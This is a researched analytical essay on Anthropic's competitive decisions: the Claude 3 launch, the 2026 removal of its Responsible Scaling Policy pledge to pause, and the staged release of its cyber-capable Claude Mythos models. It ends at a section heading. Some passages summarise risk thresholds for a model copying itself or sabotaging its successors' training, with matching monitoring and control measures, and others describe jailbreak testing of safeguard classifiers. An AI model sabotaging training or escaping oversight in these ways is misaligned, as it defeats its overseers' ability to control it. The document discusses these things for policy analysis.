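Most of the GPT-4 figures dated from March 2023, when the model was released. OpenAI had since launched an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic conceded in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for it. In one researcher's comparison of published scores, GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test that both had taken. Another tester gave both models 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus's most impressive result was on GPQA, for which nobody had yet published a GPT-4 Turbo score.

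Anthropic's defenders used these figures to argue that Claude 3 had roughly matched what OpenAI already sold, a year after GPT-4's release, and that OpenAI presumably had a stronger model on the way. A rough match would be compatible with Moskovitz's version of the commitment, which ruled out only a "meaningful" advance.

But test scores don't capture everything that customers notice. A researcher who had used the scores to argue that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier partly retreated after working with it for a day. The researcher found it noticeably better than GPT-4 at coding and mathematical reasoning, and concluded that it did advance the frontier at least a little. Critics also pointed out that if Claude 3 was no better than its peers, Anthropic's advertising was misleading, and if it was better, Anthropic had moved the frontier.

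A small lead can also put pressure on a rival, because customers switch to whichever model they think is best. Several people in the discussion said they would move from ChatGPT to Claude, and one imagined managers at OpenAI telling staff to hurry. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, but the evidence links the timing to Google's conference instead.

The defenders have the stronger argument about how capable Claude 3 was, but the critics have the stronger one about what Anthropic was trying to do. The defence also applies only to that launch, and Anthropic's later models plainly advanced the frontier.

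### A promise or a plan

People who think Anthropic broke a commitment rely mainly on the agreement between witnesses as different as Moskovitz and Gwern, and on staff having said similar things. The supposed misunderstanding also worked in Anthropic's favour, because engineers who fear a race are more willing to join a lab they believe isn't racing. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety gave Amodei more credit than other chief executives because he had withheld Claude. The reputation also reached OpenAI, where, Gwern recalled, Altman's attempt to remove Helen Toner from the board began with a paper she had co-written that briefly mentioned Anthropic's restraint. Critics argue that if Amodei knew what his supporters believed and let them believe it, the absence of a document is little excuse.

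Nobody has produced a written promise, though. The sentence critics quote most often, about not wishing to advance the rate of progress, gives a reason for not publishing research and sets no rule about launches. In the same statement, Anthropic called safety research on frontier systems a major reason for its existence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published six months later, tied the training of stronger models to safety measures and did not require the company to stay behind its competitors. One participant more sympathetic to Anthropic thought that people in AI safety tend to mistake statements of current intention for solemn vows. He complained that they had attacked Anthropic over a single offhand line and had even put it in a song.

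Critics replied that the policy did not mention replacing an earlier one. Readers who already believed that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier took the policy as an additional limit and had no reason to see it as permission to go ahead. The critics wanted Anthropic either to say that it had changed its mind or to apologise for the misunderstanding. The sympathetic participant agreed that a statement would be welcome but did not blame the company for keeping quiet, given how its critics treated everything else it published. That is a weak excuse for a company that thinks its own technology might be catastrophic, because it still needs to explain itself even when a hostile audience makes that unpleasant.

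Two long critical essays reopened the question in 2025. In the discussion around them, one writer said they had brought up Moskovitz's belief with Anthropic employees at a social event. Some employees had answered that there was never an explicit commitment, though staying behind the frontier might have been the company's "de facto" priority for a time. The writer listed possible explanations: Moskovitz and Gwern had read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei had expressed himself badly, changed his mind, been deliberately vague, lied to them, or misled himself. An employee who had been at Anthropic since 2021 replied to one of the essays that many of its factual claims were wrong, but gave no details.

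Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another early investor, doubted that Anthropic had needed money from people worried about AI risk. He thought its founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. Tallinn has an obvious interest in the matter, but prominent AI researchers did find funding easily at the time. If he is right, any benefit to Anthropic came more from recruitment and goodwill than from money.

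A change of plan fits the evidence best. It accounts for the detailed policy that Gwern described in October 2022, the ambitions in the 2023 pitch, and Amodei's remark about staying on the frontier once the ecosystem had changed, without requiring anyone to have lied. Anthropic is still open to criticism, because people gave it money, work or public support on the strength of the old plan, and it seems never to have told them plainly that the plan was over.

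### Whether safety work requires a place at the frontier

Some of Anthropic's defenders think that staying behind would have been a mistake, whatever Amodei said. In 2023 Anthropic gave research reasons for being at the frontier. It said that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also said that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to study them to produce convincing evidence of it. In January 2026, in the "constitution" that describes the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

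These are good reasons to build frontier models, but they don't show that Anthropic had to sell them first. Under the policy Gwern remembered, its researchers could have studied the strongest systems while customers used weaker ones. The best argument against that policy is probably the cost of training. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the generation after that. A lab with a second-rate product might not be able to raise such sums, so it could lose its access to frontier models. By this argument, the more Anthropic's rivals spend, the more commercial Anthropic has to be.

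*Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024) defends the launch on different grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best product, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment. With several comparable companies, investors would not know which one would win, so they would divide their money and expect lower profits. The post considers the objection that an agreement to stop becomes less likely with more leading companies, and answers that no such agreement was in sight anyway. The argument is weak where it assumes that total investment stays the same. A second successful lab can also persuade investors to put more money into the whole field, and Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 makes the assumption hard to believe.

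Amodei has since accepted part of his critics' argument. In his November 2026 essay, he set a leading company's extra influence against the fact that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He said that Anthropic had spent six years trying to manage this tension and had surely made many mistakes, but that its record supported the overall strategy. He wrote that at many points it had given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He added in a footnote that a company can encourage good practice without being in the lead, only less powerfully. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra speed, and he did not estimate either.

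### A private assurance and a public rule

Even if Amodei said exactly what Gwern and Moskovitz remember, the assurance would have been difficult to enforce. In Gwern's version, Anthropic could train whatever it liked and was limited only in what it sold. Moskovitz's version depended on the word "meaningfully", which could have allowed almost any launch that did not startle the industry. Neither man could point to a written promise when Claude 3 appeared, so the argument was about memory and tone as much as about the model. Anthropic's written pledge to pause did not survive competition either, but when the company removed it in February 2026, anyone could compare the old wording with the new and read the company's reasons.

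Another weakness of the remembered policy was that it limited Anthropic's position relative to its rivals but not its speed. If OpenAI moved faster, Anthropic could move faster too and still be second. Following the policy required little sacrifice in 2023, when Anthropic may not have been able to beat GPT-4 anyway, so the modest early versions of Claude are weak evidence that the company was holding itself back. The policy would have required a large sacrifice only once Anthropic had a model that could take the lead, and by then the company was raising billions of dollars to build that model's successors.

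One participant in the 2024 discussion proposed that a company state its policy publicly, keep the right to change it, and promise to tell everyone clearly when it did. This would bind the company less than a vow but more than a passing remark. Anthropic could have made such a commitment in 2022 without giving up any freedom to compete. It would then have had to announce, before launching Claude 3, that it no longer meant to stay behind the frontier, and the people who had joined or funded it because they expected it to stay behind could have objected before the decision was final.

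## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal in 2026

Anthropic put its promise to pause in writing, unlike the assurance that Gwern and Moskovitz remembered. It published the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and removed it on 24 February 2026. It revised the policy three times in between, and some of those revisions weakened the promise.

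### How the first version worked

The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to help an attacker much, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

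Each level required containment measures before Anthropic trained such a model, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used it. At level 3, containment mostly meant security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and theft would be expensive even for governments. Before deployment, world-class experts had to try, and fail, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

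Anthropic planned to test its models for level 3 during training, at least every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

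If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and examine the model. If it concluded that the test was too conservative, it could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise it had to wait until it had built the containment measures and defined the next safety level. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

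Anthropic presented its pledge to pause as a real constraint. Its statement for the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

### The exception for competitors

In 2023 Anthropic almost completely ruled out loosening its safety rules because of its rivals' behaviour. A footnote to the rules said it would measure the risk from its models as if other companies' language models did not exist, to avoid a race to the bottom. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

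Anthropic widened this exception in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in October 2024, according to GovAI. Version 2.2 (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, an argument it had rejected in 2023. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. These terms appeared in a footnote to a sentence about how the company could amend the policy. In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause on rivals.

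### The missing definition of level 4

In 2023 Anthropic left level 4 undefined because it did not know what safeguards a much stronger model would need. It promised to define the level and tests for it before training its first level 3 model. When it activated its level 3 protections in May 2025, critics accused it of breaking that promise. Version 2.2 of its policy, published the same month, described some more dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping a government's weapons programme, but not the safeguards they would require. Anthropic planned to add those in a later update.

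Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March, in version 2.1, and recorded the change in the policy's changelog. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also switched on the level 3 protections as a precaution because it could no longer show that the risk was low, so the original deadline arguably never strictly arrived.

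Anthropic broke no promise under the rules in force that May, but it reached level 3 without a plan for level 4, which the 2023 commitment was meant to prevent. Publicly cancelling the deadline was better than silently missing it, though doing so less than two months beforehand gave people who had relied on it little time to object.

Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard on 14 May, shortly before applying it. The standard no longer covered "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many people getting round the model's filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it.

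### What Anthropic will do alone

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the company's next threshold for AI that does AI research, which was the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already met most of its requirements. The higher thresholds did carry that risk, because they required protecting the model's weights against governments.

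Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to all frontier developers |
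|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its level 3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-funded expert teams, probably with security against state hackers |
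| Commit sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of its successors | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour and on how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that the model will not do this in a way that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, attempt ambitious security research and publish an externally reviewed report | Make a strong argument that hostile governments, company insiders and the model itself are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

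Anthropic kept all its existing protections but gave up the obligation to have stronger ones ready before building stronger models. GovAI notes that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plan.

Two kinds of publication partly replace the pledge. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments. By 2 April, it had met two of them by launching several unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards. Launching a research project is much easier than getting results from it, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the projects.

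Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It may still go ahead by arguing that its own contribution to the danger is small, but it must then compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic needs the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information.

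### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the new policy contains what is left of the duty to pause. Anthropic must delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
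- There is strong evidence that every competitor which has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's individual safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and no more expensive to adopt, but does not promise to delay while doing so.

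Anthropic is therefore obliged to wait only while it has a large lead. This makes some sense, because a company far ahead can stop for a few months without being overtaken. But Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, and it has a commercial reason to think that its rivals are close behind.

The appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If Anthropic, a cautious rival and a reckless one were all within a few months of a highly capable model, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because the duty doesn't apply if even one company lacks good safeguards.

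In version 3.0, Anthropic applied the term "highly capable" to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model that could help design a new pathogen but not speed up research this much would therefore not trigger either duty to delay.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April 2026, after readers of version 3.0 asked for clarification, the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so, though this creates no new duty. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

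Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, leaves the situations in Appendix A unchanged but redefines "highly capable". To meet the new definition, Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Progress would not meet the speed test if AI did much of the research but the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also now requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports, rather than all staff with regular clearance, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

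### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the point more bluntly in his remark to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave further reasons in the post announcing version 3.0. The thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected, so a model crossing one was not the clear signal to other companies and governments that it had hoped for. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

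Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish safety frameworks, but American federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The stronger safeguards looked too hard for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined level 4 loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy.

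These reasons are not fully independent. If adequate security is impossible today, a company with no competitors can wait until it becomes possible, so this is a reason to drop the pledge only because others would carry on in the meantime. Vague thresholds would have made the old policy hard to apply even without a race. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of competition ending a commitment, because Anthropic said so itself. The company acted in anticipation, not in response to a particular launch by a rival.

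### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the pledge was a mistake from the start. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with the evaluator METR, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says he began pushing for the change the next month. If so, the change was not a hasty reaction to events in early 2026, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon the week the change was made.

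Karnofsky argues that the pledge made it harder to be honest about risk. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow, because the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that its models would cross those thresholds within two years.

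He also thinks goals motivate people best when they are difficult but possible. The level 3 rules pushed many departments to cooperate on stopping people from getting weapons advice out of Claude, which he believes would not have happened otherwise. The level 4 rules had no such effect, because they seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or improve security gradually.

Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, it would probably not alarm anyone into action. Without clear proof of danger, he argues, Anthropic would look deluded, and some competitors would use the pause to recruit its staff and raise money. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but does not think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

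Karnofsky has an interest in defending a policy he wrote for his employer, but his point about pressure is persuasive because it reflects badly on how the old system worked at Anthropic. It also supports a different remedy, because if a company is tempted to misjudge its own models when the right answer would hurt its business, an outside body could judge them instead. Anthropic has moved towards outside review but requires it only for highly capable models, which is very late. Karnofsky says that few organisations are both expert and independent enough to do the reviews, and that he would ideally have set the requirement somewhat earlier.

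### Whether the pledge ever bound Anthropic

There is no public record of the pledge forcing Anthropic to stop a training run. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force a pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

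Anthropic also tended to adjust its rules when they became inconvenient. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, that some tests had not used basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that in one area it had not established the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these lapses, which it judged had created no more than minimal risk. The new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds of testing and dropped the fixed margin. Early signs of self-replication also no longer triggered level 3 automatically. There was a reasonable technical case for each change, since rushed tests are less reliable, but almost every change made a pause less likely.

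The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters remain a burden on the company and on customers whose harmless requests they sometimes refuse. The pledge therefore changed how Anthropic released its models, but there is little sign that it slowed their development. The pledge would have become harder to keep at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic removed it before its models reached them.

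### More honest and also weaker

Researchers at GovAI initially disliked version 3.0 but viewed it more favorably after studying it more closely. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exception for competitors instead of pausing, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its models added. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

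In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the truth was better than breaking the commitment later, but he did not think this excused Anthropic for having made it. He wrote, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He also pointed out that the old exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards only after a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas now Anthropic can cross first. He slightly overstates this, because Appendix A still holds Anthropic back if it is far ahead, but he is right about a close race.

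The new policy is a more honest forecast of what Anthropic will do, but it is also weaker in substance. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet a high standard or publicly justify an exception. Now it starts from a lower standard and has to do more only if it is well ahead or its competitors are careful. GovAI expects that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less outcry than a broken pledge to pause.

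A conditional promise can be strong. For example, a company could promise to pause if two named rivals also paused and let inspectors check, which would give those rivals a reason to agree. Appendix A instead depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is hard to get because companies hide their most advanced models from each other. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and does not expect it to solve the coordination problem.

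Anthropic could also have made more promises that would have been fairly easy to keep regardless of what competitors did. GovAI suggests minimum staffing for the goals in the Roadmap, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

### Trust in Anthropic and in other companies

Critics were angriest about how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

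Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so it was never unbreakable. But Anthropic had described it to a government as a commitment, and its senior staff had scolded people for doubting it, which encouraged the public to rely on it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Several critics saw the episode as a repeat of the dispute over Claude 3. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but that it should never have published it. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt its own interests by doing so.

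GovAI feared that the damage could also spread to the 11 companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, if they weakened theirs without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Mowshowitz expected the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Karnofsky replied that no frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy, so little was lost by admitting it.

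OpenAI's framework still called for a pause, and in August 2026 the company paused training for two weeks. This is some evidence against the gloomiest predictions, but the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI a strong reason to stop anyway.

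## Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to sell it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own programs before attackers had a similar tool. Nine weeks later, Anthropic publicly released a version with extra safeguards.

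### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

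Mythos Preview had improved most at turning software flaws into working attacks, which is what makes a flaw dangerous. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done this only twice in several hundred attempts on the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could do it very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, using a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reported that no model had taken it over before.

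Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

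Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to limit the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It judged that catastrophic risk in the areas covered by that policy, its own safety framework, remained low.

Restricting customers' access to Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales but did not slow its research, because its own staff could still use the model. They had been using an early version since 24 February. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Technical staff later estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though Anthropic thought its overall progress had sped up by much less.

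Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. It did not set a date or specify a test that the safeguards had to pass.

### OpenAI's competing models

OpenAI responded within a week, announcing GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April. This was a version of an existing model that refused fewer requests from security professionals. OpenAI also said it would extend its programme for vetted users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI also said its existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of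 its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be good enough for stronger models.

The stronger one was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives figures of 3 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest single tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth too when AISI let it use more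 compute.

| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies and researchers |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with fewer refusals for verified defenders |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with a weaker model answering risky requests |
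| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |

AISI named only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as models that had clearly exceeded its earlier trend. It put no Google model, and no model with downloadable weights, in the same class. So by May Anthropic had one close competitor in this field, OpenAI, which was already selling GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 scored highly, but not every customer could use it to attack a network. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the public version refuses to write an attack on a publicly known flaw, while a verified defender gets working code. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and it was hardly more skilled than the ordinary model. To keep the same abilities away from criminals, OpenAI used filters for the public and looser rules for people it had checked, while Anthropic at first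 kept Claude Mythos away from the public altogether. AISI had not been able to test the final version of OpenAI's filters properly.

### What the partners fixed

On 22 May Anthropic reported in an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with the help of Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total.

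The figures for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, are more complete and less encouraging. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 suspected serious flaws. People had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that 97 of the 1,596 reported had been fixed.

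Anthropic explained that flaws had become much harder to check and repair than to find. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also expected many more repairs, because developers by convention get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. That is a fair defence of the low number of repairs, but it also shows how short the restriction was. Anthropic opened its next model to the public after 63 days, when even a flaw it had reported on the first day could still have been within its 90 days.

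Outsiders could check little of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The security firm VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of software flaws and found 40 entries crediting Anthropic's researchers, only one explicitly tied to Glasswing. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so some secrecy was unavoidable. Mozilla fixed the flaws in its software rather than just listing them, which is probably the best evidence that the head start did some good.

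### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier detects either, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 does not have the cybersecurity classifiers.

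Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, and for the time being they caught most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and said this lost it some customer goodwill. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. None found one, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

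On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations into the programme. It said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic said that its safeguards were now robust enough.

Anthropic cannot have built the safeguards in the seven days between its 2 June statement and the launch. It later disclosed that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, and testers had been attacking Fable 5's safeguards for weeks. The statement was therefore out of date or badly worded. A kinder reading is that Anthropic had hoped for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones that also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic came close to saying so at the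 launch, when it said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

### Staged release or collapse

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company went from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public release in less than three months. Several facts suggest that competition may have hurried it. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for almost seven weeks, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On 1 June it had also confidentially filed for its share sale, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

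The filing is the weakest of these pressures. Anthropic's shares did not start trading until November, so the company had little need to hurry in June, even though a best-selling product helps a company sell shares. GPT-5.5 matters more, because customers who wanted the strongest model for ordinary programming could buy OpenAI's model but not Mythos Preview.

The evidence that Anthropic was following its plan is stronger. It had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once safeguards were in place. It then released two new Opus models, and by late May it was exempting vetted security professionals from the cybersecurity safeguards on its public models, so it had apparently carried out the trial run it promised. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Google's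 internal slides and messages contradicted its account of Bard, but nobody has produced internal documents that contradict Penn. Fable 5 was also better than anything OpenAI or Google sold, by Anthropic's own tests, so the company was not rushing out a weak product to catch up.

Some of the delay may have come from a shortage of computing power rather than restraint. Anthropic was short even in June, when it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. It might have struggled to serve the public in April, whatever it thought of the risk.

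The staged release went roughly as announced, though the final stage looks hurried. The plan's main weakness was that Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough and had never said how it would measure them. A company under pressure can say it has met such a condition whenever it needs to, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

Anthropic did keep the part of the restriction that mattered most for security, because it never put the version without cybersecurity safeguards on general sale. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 companies had access to that version by early June. In October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic loosened the restriction by replacing the invitations with three levels of access that security teams could apply for. The resulting system closely resembles the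 one OpenAI had in April, with filters for the public and exemptions for people the company has checked.

### The government's order of 12 June

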